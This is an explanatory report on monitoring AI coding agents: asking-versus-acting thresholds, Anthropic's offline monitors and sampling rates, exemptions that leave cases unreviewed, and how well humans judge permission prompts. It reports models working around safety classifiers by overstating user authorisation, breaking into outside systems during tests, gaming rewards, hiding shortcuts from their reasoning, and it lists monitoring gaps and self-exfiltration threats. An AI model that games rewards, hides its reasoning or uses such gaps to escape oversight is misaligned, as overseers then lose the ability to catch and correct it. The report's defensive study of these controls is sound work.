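An agent can also stop and ask before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, worked out when it should. If a is the agent's chance of being right, c the cost of asking and H the cost of a mistake, the agent should ask when:

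**a < 1 − c / H**

This is the earlier review threshold applied to the agent's decision to ask, assuming that a review always prevents the mistake. If making a mistake is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. With a $5 review and a $50,000 loss, it should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure.

The researchers tested eight language models on decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan or whether a comment was toxic. Each model made a prediction, with a hint about how accurate such predictions usually were, and then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would pass the case to a person half the time.

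The thresholds varied widely, even between models from the same company. GPT-5-mini's was 53% and GPT-5-nano's was 91%. By the formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as though a mistake were about twice as bad as asking a question, and GPT-5-nano as though it were eleven times as bad. Two other models had estimated thresholds above 100%, which means they would tend to ask even when certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. A company that replaces its agent's model could therefore unintentionally change how often the agent asks.

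The models also misjudged their own accuracy and were overconfident in 66% of model-condition combinations. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

Instructions helped some models choose correctly between acting and asking. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told that a mistake counted four times as heavily as a question and was given more room to reason. A small model trained on worked examples of the calculation behind this choice reached almost 100%, including on a type of decision it hadn't trained on. However, it relied on a hint that gave its chance of being right, and its score fell to about 84% without that hint. An agent about to delete a folder seldom has such a figure, and these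 tests involved simple either-or predictions, not tool use.

Anthropic designed auto mode to nudge Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request or instructions call for them. This means fewer interruptions, but it also gives the user fewer chances to say what the agent may do, and most of the classifier's known mistakes are about what the user has allowed.

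## How are agents' records flagged and reviewed afterwards?

A check made before an action can't take the action's outcome into account, and some harmful actions get through. Offline monitoring can find them afterwards. A language model reads the stored records of what agents did and flags suspicious ones, a second stage discards likely false alarms, and people read the rest. This is the closest equivalent of a broker's exception report, but it uses a model's judgement instead of a formula such as the turnover rate.

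Suppose the online shop runs a monitor every night. The monitor gives the refund trajectory 80 out of 100, because the agent deleted a database when the developer had only asked it to fix a test. The threshold is 70, so the record goes to a second model. The error message that led the agent to the database quotes a few of the orders in it. The second model discards the flag if those orders belong to "Test Customer" and keeps it if they have real names and addresses. In that case, a reviewer restores the orders from a backup the next morning.

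Auto mode's classifier never receives that error message. An offline monitor can read everything, and it can run slowly because no agent is waiting for its answer.

### What Anthropic's two monitors read

An appendix to Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives the most detailed public account of such a system, which covers the agents that Anthropic's own staff use. The website ai.rud.is lists the main figures. One of the system's two monitors runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only completions, which are what the agent's model writes in a single call, including its reasoning and any tool calls. The other runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which is everything the agent's model received for that call, such as the user's instructions and earlier tool results.

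Anthropic samples some kinds of traffic much more heavily than others. In the table, a scaffold is the program that runs an agent's loop around the model. The last column is calculated on the assumption that Anthropic samples each call independently.

| Traffic inside Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Chance of sampling at least one of 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Completion | 100% | 100% |
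| Completions with reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion | 5% | 64% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and completion | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.4% |

The only traffic that Anthropic monitors in full goes to a monitor that doesn't see the user's instructions. This is a limitation because many of an agent's worst mistakes concern what the user has allowed. In its assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A monitor that reads only the completion would see the overstated claim but couldn't check it against the user's instructions.

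Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages but not the agent's reasoning, so the two checks partly cover each other's gaps.

### What a thin sample can catch

The chances in the table come from the earlier formula for false flags in a long session, with the sampling rate in place of the false-positive rate. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, an agent that makes 20 harmful calls has about a 4% chance of having any of them sampled. It would have to make 347 before the chance passed 50%. A sampled call reaches a person only if the monitor flags it and the second stage keeps the flag. If the monitor flagged 80% of the harmful calls it read, and the second stage kept 80% of those flags, the chance that any of the 20 reached a person would be about 2.5%.

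The number of harmful sessions that get sampled depends on whether Anthropic samples single calls or whole sessions. ai.rud.is doesn't specify which, though the categories are mostly completions and tool calls, which suggests sampling by call. If 1,000 sessions each contained 20 harmful calls, a 0.2% sample would include about 40 harmful calls under either method. Those calls would come from about 39 different sessions if Anthropic sampled by call, but from only two if it sampled by session. Sampling by call reaches many more harmful sessions, but the monitor gets only one step of each and may not recognise it as harmful.

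The monitor that reads prompts receives more than one step at a time, because an agent's prompt usually repeats the conversation so far. This is probably why roughly half of the text from agent scaffolds reaches that monitor at some point, even though Anthropic samples at most a quarter of the calls. It also makes early harm easier to find than late harm. Suppose an agent does something harmful at the tenth of 500 calls, and every later prompt includes a record of it. At a 0.2% sampling rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one sampled call contains the evidence. If the harm comes at the last call, the chance is 0.2%.

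The 63% figure is an optimistic estimate for a real session, because agents may drop the relevant line when they condense long conversations, and a monitor may overlook one bad command among hundreds of ordinary ones.

A thin sample can measure common problems but is poor at finding rare ones. If 1% of calls contain some fault, a 0.2% sample of a million calls would include about 20 examples, enough to show the fault is widespread. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the documentation for the model Mythos Preview, offline monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%). At that rate, Anthropic would have to sample 0.2% of at least 250 million completions to expect to include one such transfer. The true rate may be higher than two in a million, because the figure leaves out any transfers the monitor missed.

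Anthropic's sampling rates follow the principle of spending most effort where harm is most likely. It reads a quarter of impactful tool calls and almost none of the miscellaneous traffic. But someone has to decide beforehand which traffic is dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to ai.rud.is, all of those incidents occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

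### From 30,000 agents to 50 cases

Few flags reach a human reviewer. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A monitor checked each action before it ran. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. The offline system flagged one or two transcripts per thousand for further review, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

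ai.rud.is gives the same weekly number and identifies the reviewers as AI control researchers, who study how to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to. Fifty cases are not much work. If each were a session of 500 actions, reading all 50 would take about 70 hours, or two people's working week. Models therefore do nearly all the reviewing, and the result depends heavily on what they discard.

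If the offline system examined 200,000 transcripts a week (an invented figure), it would flag 200 to 400 of them, and the later stages would drop 75% to 88% of those flags before anyone read them. Most of the dropped flags would probably be false alarms, but the reviewers would have no way of knowing about any that weren't.

Neither account explains whether 50 is the number of cases that cross a threshold or the number the researchers have time to read. With a fixed threshold, a faulty update that made agents reckless would raise that week's number, which would itself be a warning. If the researchers read only the top 50, the number would stay the same and the additional cases would go unread. A company that uses a fixed quota should therefore also track how many cases scored high enough to warrant review.

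Anthropic has had trouble keeping up with flags elsewhere, in model training. It trains models partly on practice tasks that automatically reward success. Software checks these tasks for faults, such as a way to collect the reward without doing the work, and a person then has to rule on each flagged task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than this system could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems and reinstated these only after someone had fixed them.

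Pausing the source this way is easier with practice tasks than with 30,000 agents whose work the rest of the company is waiting for.

### What a late review can still repair

The delay between an action and its review can include waiting for the session to end, then for the monitor to run, and then for a reviewer to reach the record. How much the delay matters depends on the kind of harm.

Some harm continues until somebody stops it. If an agent wrongly issues ten $20 refunds an hour, a review after a day limits the loss to $4,800, compared with $33,600 after a week. An organisation can work out what faster reviews of such harm are worth by multiplying the loss per hour by the hours saved.

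Other harm can be undone, but only for a while. If the shop keeps its backups for 14 days, a reviewer can restore the deleted orders only until the backup expires. In the earlier formula, r, the chance that a review prevents the harm, drops suddenly at that point. The order of review should therefore depend on deadlines as well as risk, so that someone reads every flagged deletion at the shop within 14 days, even if other cases have higher scores.

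Anthropic had a reversible problem of this kind in February 2026, while training Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits. Because Anthropic discovered the problem late, it lost three days of training, and it would have lost far more without a suitable copy.

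A review can't reverse the third kind of harm, such as an email that has sent the customer list to a stranger, but it can limit the consequences, for instance by prompting the shop to warn its customers. The August Risk Report covers irreversible threats in a separate claim and concludes that catastrophic harm from them is likely to be mitigated. According to thezvi, the argument concentrates on models that copy themselves out of the company and models that keep running inside it without proper control. thezvi is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from copying themselves out.

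Offline monitoring adds little protection if a copy of the model leaves the company's systems, because the company no longer controls that copy. Preventing this requires security measures and monitors that act while the agent is working. After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that detects attempts to escape or an unexpected internet connection. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

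Anthropic has also asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the models continuously and to tell the monitor which systems the test covers. Without that information, a monitor would have trouble distinguishing an intended attack on a practice server from an attack on somebody's real one. Context also helps when a monitor reviews stored records. The shop's monitor would judge the refund trajectory better if it knew that the company's standing instructions were to leave customer data alone.

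### Flags that depend on written reasoning

An agent's reasoning is often the easiest part of its record to judge. A command that edits a test file may be innocent, but if the agent has just written that it will change the test because it can't fix the code, the purpose is clear. Monitors that read reasoning depend on agents continuing to write down their intentions.

Training can stop an agent from mentioning some of its shortcuts in its reasoning. Suppose a developer tries to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally penalises what it writes about them in its reasoning. In this invented example, an agent built on the model took 100 shortcuts a week before the training and mentioned 90 of them. Afterwards, it still takes 100 a week but mentions only 40.

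Training makes a model less likely to produce what is penalized. Here, training penalized text about shortcuts, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving out that text and still taking the shortcuts.

A monitor that reads only reasoning could have caught up to 90 of the shortcuts before the training, but at most 40 afterwards. It would also raise far fewer flags, which a manager could easily mistake for better behaviour.

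Anthropic found that it had made a mistake of this kind by accidentally training on the model's reasoning in a fraction of its training runs, and traced the cause to several faulty settings. The company tries hard to avoid such training because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The finding also weakens one of the Risk Report's main arguments, that Claude models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. thezvi objects that this argument assumes Anthropic detects misalignment mainly through written reasoning, and asks what happens if a model can work out when nobody is monitoring it.

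If a developer trains a model on its monitor's flags, the model may learn to avoid being flagged instead of avoiding the behaviour. When Anthropic added its new classifier to training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

A company that rents its model has no control over any of this, but it can avoid depending on reasoning alone by running one monitor on the agent's reasoning and another on its tool calls and their results, then comparing their flags. If the reasoning monitor's flags drop by half after a model update while the other monitor's stay level, the most likely explanation is that the agent's reasoning now reveals less. If both drop, the agent's behaviour may have improved.

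### How the system has changed since February

Anthropic has widened its offline monitoring during 2026. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on automatic offline monitoring of its staff's use of Claude Code. The report also lists informal monitoring, which depends on staff noticing problems during ordinary work.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), published with Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring had improved since the previous model. It also discloses errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't consider these errors a significant safety risk for Mythos Preview, but judged that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

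The biggest gap was in tests of the models, especially those run by outside organisations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only had software review a sample of the transcripts afterwards. On August 31, after the break-ins, it announced that offline monitoring now covered most other forms of agent use inside the company. The sampling rates in the table predate that change, so some may have risen since.

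A staff member of METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, spent three weeks in February and March looking for weaknesses in the monitoring. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new ones, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. According to the August report, monitoring doesn't cover all agent use. The report omits details of known weaknesses, partly to keep them out of future models' training data.

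A test of one stage can give a misleading impression of the whole. Three days after publishing the April update, Anthropic corrected its account of a similar exercise on the software that monitors training, to say that the testers had attacked one key component rather than the full system. Even a perfect score on a test of the component that scores transcripts would not measure how many problems are missed because sampling leaves out a transcript or a later filter drops a flag.

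### What outsiders can check, and what other companies publish

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the section of the August report that contains the raised risk rating. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised the rating as a precaution but acknowledged that its own arguments probably still supported "very low".

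The public version omits details of the monitoring's known weaknesses, so readers can't tell how far to rely on the published sampling rates. They depend on outside reviewers with more access for that judgment.

METR's access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its monitoring and did not measure how well the monitor worked. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, none of which altered a conclusion. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

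METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was a pilot assessment of the risk that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running outside their developers' control. All four companies took part.

Anthropic has argued that other developers should regularly publish measurements like its own, although Business Today notes that they have no standard method for making them. Google, Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have published sampling rates for their internal agents or the number of cases their reviewers read each week. OpenAI has published how its automatic reviewer handled 10,000 actions, but the reviewer made those decisions before the actions ran. A company setting up its own offline monitoring therefore has one detailed example for comparison, Anthropic's, and Anthropic has far more researchers and much cheaper access to its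 own models than most companies that use agents.

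## Why can default settings leave whole classes of cases unreviewed?

A harmful action can escape review because the monitor scored it too low or because the monitor never received it. The monitor's measured error rate includes only the first kind of failure. For example, if an agent deletes the online shop's orders, the deletion counts as a miss when the monitor reads the command and scores it too low, but it isn't counted when the agent runs on a laptop that sends no records to the monitor.

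Cases usually go unreviewed because of a setting. Someone leaves a data source unconnected, exempts a type of activity or keeps a vendor's default limit, often for a sensible reason, and reviewers then see none of the cases that setting excludes.

### How an exemption can improve the error rate

Suppose the shop's agents run 100 harmful shell commands and make 60 harmful file edits in a year. The monitor flags 90 of the commands but only 10 of the edits, because edits are harder to judge. A manager then exempts file edits to save money.

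| | File edits checked | File edits exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions examined | 160 | 100 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 100 | 90 |
| False-negative rate | 37.5% | 10% |
| Share of all harmful actions flagged | 62.5% | 56% |

The false-negative rate falls by almost three quarters, although the shop now catches fewer harmful actions than before. The last row gives the protection the shop actually has:

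**share of harm flagged = share of harm examined × (1 − false-negative rate)**

A company rarely knows what share of harm its reviewers examine, so it may instead report coverage, the share of agent activity that happens on connected machines. Coverage can also mislead. If 2% of the shop's agent activity happens on unconnected laptops, coverage is 98%, but those laptops might belong to the only employees who can change the live database.

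Missed and unexamined cases also differ when an agent tries again. A monitor that misses 17% of harmful actions has a good chance of catching at least one of several attempts, unless its misses cluster, but an exempt action gets through every time because the monitor never examines it.

The table lists six settings that can remove a class of cases from review, with an invented example from the shop and a real example for each.

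| Setting | What the shop would miss | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| A data source is not connected | Everything agents do on employees' laptops | TD Bank, JPMorgan, agents on an Anthropic cluster |
| A type of activity is exempt | An edit to the file that sets the refund limit | File edits in Claude Code |
| A vendor's limit doesn't fit the business | Every $20 refund, if flags start at $1,000 | Merrill Lynch |
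| The sampling rate is close to zero | Almost every step of a one-off task | Anthropic's security tests |
| An allow rule is too broad | Any deletion that the agent writes as a Python script | Claude Code users' own rules |
| One switch controls both blocking and logging | Every flag from the accounts it applies to | Anthropic's contractor platforms |

### Activity that never reaches the monitor

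According to the Justice Department, the monitoring software at TD Bank's American business left out most cheques, all domestic ACH transfers (which carry payments such as wages and bills), and several other kinds of transaction. As a result, the bank failed to monitor 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. The American business pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering, and the bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in total to the Justice Department and financial regulators.

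TD could have tested its scenario rules thoroughly on the remaining 8% without learning anything about the other 92%. Its managers knew about the exclusions and kept the compliance budget flat while the business grew. The Justice Department found that three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. Better coverage would not have stopped all of it, because the largest network made big cash deposits in front of bank employees and gave some of them gift cards.

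JPMorgan's gap seems to have been an accident. In March 2024, the OCC fined the bank $250 million and the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million over its surveillance of trading by its staff and clients. The OCC found that the bank had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 trading venues, and the Federal Reserve said the failings lasted from 2014 to 2023. JPMorgan said its review of the missing data found no misconduct by employees and no harm to clients, but for years the bank had no way of knowing whether there was any.

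Neither gap would have shown up in a queue of alerts. A JPMorgan reviewer who opened every alert on time would have had no reason to think about a venue that produced no alerts.

The subagents that deleted jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster went unmonitored in a similar way. ai.rud.is reports that neither the employee who started the task nor the subagents were covered by the company's logging of AI use or its offline monitoring. Anthropic believes that controls it has since added would very likely have stopped the subagents from skipping permission checks. However, when it published the August Risk Report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources. On August 31, Anthropic said it was also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

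Missing logs are worse than missing reviews. Anthropic also leaves some non-coding use out of offline monitoring, according to a passage of the Risk Report that thezvi quotes, but it logs most of that traffic. If the company later suspects a problem there, it can read the logs, which it can't do for the subagents.

### Limits that don't fit the business

Monitoring software comes with rules and limits that the vendor chose without knowing the customer, such as Merrill Lynch's ten-second limit for matching trades. If someone waited a minute between two trades, the software received both, but the pair could never produce an alert. The firm could still have truthfully reported full coverage of its trading data.

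With a limit of this kind, the software reads the record but has no rule that could flag it. A test would reveal the gap only if it included trades a minute apart, and a firm that builds its tests from past alerts will never have such a test. The remedy is to base test cases on the ways somebody could cause harm, without looking at the vendor's settings first.

The same problem arises with agents when a monitor lacks the evidence to recognise the harm. Wu and colleagues describe a task in which the user asked an agent to run a deployment tool. The tool existed only in compiled form, which a language model can't easily read, and it also replaced a source file with a single comment. In another task, a command meant to update a database also dropped three of its tables. Claude Code's auto mode let both tasks proceed. Both requests were legitimate, and neither command's text showed the damage.

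### One switch for blocking and logging

Anthropic pays outside vendors to supply people who converse with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the August Risk Report's disclosure that classifiers meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on these contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models, and many vendors did not screen people well enough to keep out someone with dangerous intentions.

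The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Anyone counting alerts from the contractor platforms would have found zero, the same number they would have found if the contractors had all behaved well.

Turning off blocking makes sense for some people. Red-teamers, who look for ways to make a model misbehave, can't do their work if a classifier stops every attempt. But logging doesn't interfere with their work. With separate switches for blocking and logging, Anthropic could have let the conversations continue and still had a list of the worrying ones within days.

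Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person sent during the period.

| Result of the search | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Rated high-risk by the model | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and a random 30 of the red-teaming ones. They found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

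The search examined previously unexamined cases, so it has its own false-negative rate, which is missing from The Next Web's account. Staff read none of the conversations that Sonnet 5 rated as safe. Still, the result is much better evidence than eleven months without alerts.

Anthropic concluded from the episode that similar faults it doesn't know about are more likely than it had thought. It had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February Risk Report, so nobody had assessed them. The company has raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". The gap concerned people misusing a model rather than agents acting on their own, but the same kind of switch could disable an agent monitor.

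### When almost nothing is sampled

For rare events, a very low sampling rate comes close to an exemption from review. In the clearest example, Claude models broke into outside systems during a group of security tests, and Anthropic sampled the traffic containing those tests at 0.2%. The tested models also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models.

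Anthropic has identified four such incidents, spanning seven test runs that each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. If every run had made 1,000 calls to the model, a 0.2% sample would have contained about 14 of the 7,000 calls. Some of those 14 might have included evidence of a break-in, but the monitor would have had very few chances to detect it.

More sampling would not have been enough to catch the most serious incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Most of the run went unexamined at the time because of the sampling rate, but the newer offline monitors that Anthropic later ran on the records missed the upload. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to classify the activity as posing no real risk. The same monitors caught the other incidents they were tried on.

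The replay also supports using more than one kind of check. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents in the main analysis.

After discovering that its first search had left out a set of transcripts, Anthropic widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It is now less likely that another set was overlooked, but Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts in which the first stage found no sign of internet access.

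### File edits that skip the classifier

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the first independent test of how much auto mode's exemption for edits to project files matters. They wrote 128 everyday system administration requests, such as cancelling old jobs, deleting old code branches or stored files, and restarting faulty services.

The researchers made the requests ambiguous on purpose. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the list contains job-dev-4812-a, which belongs to the user, and job-dev-4812-s, which doesn't. The researchers varied how specific the request was, how many items it could cover, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. For each request, they decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to touch.

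The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model judged whether each one stayed within the permitted items. In a sample of 50, its judgments matched a human judge's on 44.

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Exempt file edits | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
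| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 harmful actions (81%). The classifier checked and allowed 64 of these, and it never received the other 51. Its false-negative rate on the actions it checked was 70%.

The exemption explains only a small part of the 81%. If the classifier had also checked the file edits, and had been as accurate on them as on the actions it did check, it would have caught about 15 more harmful actions and wrongly blocked about 13 more harmless edits. Auto mode would still have let through 70% of the harmful actions.

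In many cases the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, so it removed entries directly from the file that listed the jobs or stored items. It wasn't trying to evade the classifier, but deleting another user's job from the list skipped the classifier check that a cancel command would have triggered.

How often this happens outside the test depends on what such a file controls. The test counted removing an entry from the list as deleting the item, but in many real systems the list is only a copy, and editing it deletes nothing. Such edits are dangerous where files in the project determine what happens elsewhere, as in systems that build servers from a written description. Even there, a later command often has to apply the change, and the classifier may check that command. Also, 49 of the 51 harmful edits came from one kind of task, requests to delete stored files.

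The 81% is compatible with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported, because Anthropic's figure comes from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side. They warn against comparing the two rates directly. In the test, the classifier also blocked 32% of the harmless actions it examined, compared with 0.4% of actions in Anthropic's real traffic. Both differences suggest the test was much harder than normal use.

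In the test, the classifier missed 94% of harmful actions when the request named a single item and 78% when the request covered a wide range, although the mix of tasks accounts for part of this difference. A command that deletes one wrong branch looks routine, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool results that would show whose branch it is. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks.

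These results describe one model and one version of auto mode from April 2026, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. However, file operations inside the project folder still skipped the classifier in the version that Wu and colleagues examined in October.

### Rules that users write for themselves

Users can create much larger gaps than a vendor's defaults do. A developer who is tired of approving every test script might tell Claude Code to allow any command that starts with "python". This seemingly narrow rule lets the agent do almost anything without approval, because a Python script can delete a folder, send a file to a stranger or start other programs.

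In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on users' settings as of June. Of active users who ran Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% had written at least one rule that allowed shell commands. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that let the agent run any code through a language such as Python. It is unclear from the wording whether the 43% is a share of all these active users or only of those with a rule. If it is only of those with a rule, it would be about 21% of all these users. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

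25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point either turned them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Anthropic published these figures to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But the figures count settings, which are easier to measure than harm. Given these figures, a company can't assume its developers' agents run with the checks described in the product's manual.

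Auto mode suspends such broad rules but leaves them in the user's settings file, so they apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Anthropic also acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

Some modes also contain broad exemptions. In Accept Edits mode, Claude Code approves file edits and a fixed set of commands inside the project folder without asking, according to Soldani. The set includes the commands for moving, copying and deleting files. If the shop's developer had been using this mode and the database folder was in the project, the agent could have deleted the database folder without a prompt or a classifier check.

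### The case for exemptions

Every monitor has exemptions, because checking everything costs time and money. Caper, the system that tests a command before approving it, typically takes 3.2 seconds to decide. If a company's agents took a million actions a day and Caper checked each one, the agents would wait almost 900 hours a day in total. Most of that time would go on actions such as opening a file, which can't damage anything.

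Checking too much can also reduce coverage. Anthropic reports that frequent permission prompts at the software company Gusto were pushing engineers towards turning off the checks altogether. Suppose a quarter of users disable a monitor that examines everything because it annoys them, and their agents do a quarter of the harm. The monitor then covers 75% of the harm. If it instead exempted file edits that account for 5% of the harm, and everyone left it on, it would cover 95%.

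Exemptions from review are easiest to justify when someone can undo the action and will check it before it can do harm. This is Anthropic's argument for exempting edits to project files. The robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code changes in the morning, so a bad edit normally affects nobody before then. If the online shop published its agents' changes automatically, a bad edit could reach customers within minutes. The shop could still restore the old file, but it couldn't recover the refunds it had paid in the meantime.

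The earlier formula for setting a threshold also applies to a whole class of actions. Exempting the class makes sense if, for an average action, the harm a check would prevent is too small to justify the check. But a class can meet that condition and still contain a small group of actions that should be checked. If one project file in a thousand controls a live system, the company should check that file and exempt the other 999. Claude Code makes a similar exception for its own settings files.

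### What makes an exemption defensible

An organisation can defend an exemption more easily if it has recorded the exemption, the reason for it and the harm it is accepting. Merrill Lynch could not explain why it had chosen its surveillance modules, so it had no basis for deciding whether the choice still made sense. A record alone is not enough, though, since TD's managers knew what their software left out.

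A written list of gaps could also help an agent that wanted to avoid monitoring. The August Risk Report acknowledges, in a passage thezvi quotes, that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the uses that Anthropic doesn't monitor, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Anthropic's models didn't mention these weaknesses when Anthropic asked them to guess the most important ones. A company should therefore keep the list where its agents can't read it. thezvi also recommends giving every output, however harmless it seems, a small random chance of review, so that no activity is certain to escape review. This would also give the company a first estimate of how much harm its exemptions let through.

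Each exemption needs an owner who has the authority to remove it. At Anthropic, nobody had updated the old instructions that led to the unmonitored subagents. Who can create an exemption also matters. A developer who downloads someone else's project might also download a settings file that turns off the permission checks. Soldani notes that Claude Code ignores that setting and starts the session with manual prompts, so the project's author can't turn off the checks for the user.

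Organisations should test the whole route from the action to the reviewer. They can send a harmless test case through every channel and check that the flag it should raise reaches a reviewer. A monthly test on Anthropic's contractor platforms would probably have exposed the faulty switch in the summer of 2025. Testing only the classifier would not have, because the classifier worked but wasn't running on that traffic.

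Somebody has to review an exemption whenever the activity it covers changes, and a yearly review is too slow for agents. An exemption for file edits might be reasonable while agents only write code, but become dangerous once a team stores its server settings in the same folder. A new tool, a new model or access to a new system should each trigger a review.

Some changes will go unannounced, so the organisation should also compare its monitor's records with an independent count. The model provider usually bills by use and can supply a total. If the provider counted a million calls last month and the monitor received 640,000, someone has to find out why the other 360,000 are missing. Some will have been exempted deliberately, and the rest will have been left out unintentionally.

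## How well do people judge what is flagged?

In three recent tests, people answering an agent's ordinary permission prompts let through between 40% and 86% of the actions they should have stopped. Researchers have much less data on trained reviewers who read a short queue of flagged records. The two jobs differ, though both involve judging suspicious actions. A developer who gets a prompt wants to finish a task and usually answers within seconds, while a reviewer's main task is to judge the action. The reviewer can also read the whole trajectory and ask a colleague whether someone authorised the action.

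### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of permission prompts comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

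The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows how their decisions overlapped. Two of its values, 137 and 110, come from subtracting figures Anthropic published.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

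Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester for every command would have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness may not be the only cause of this drop. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the command appeared, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Tiredness also can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

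The study's setting is a serious concern, though chance is not, given the number of testers. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, so a tester who assumed that nothing real was at risk had little reason to be careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, and it was an obvious one, so the result is weak evidence of how well people judge commands like the deletion in the online shop's refund task, which looks the same whether the folder holds made-up orders or real ones.

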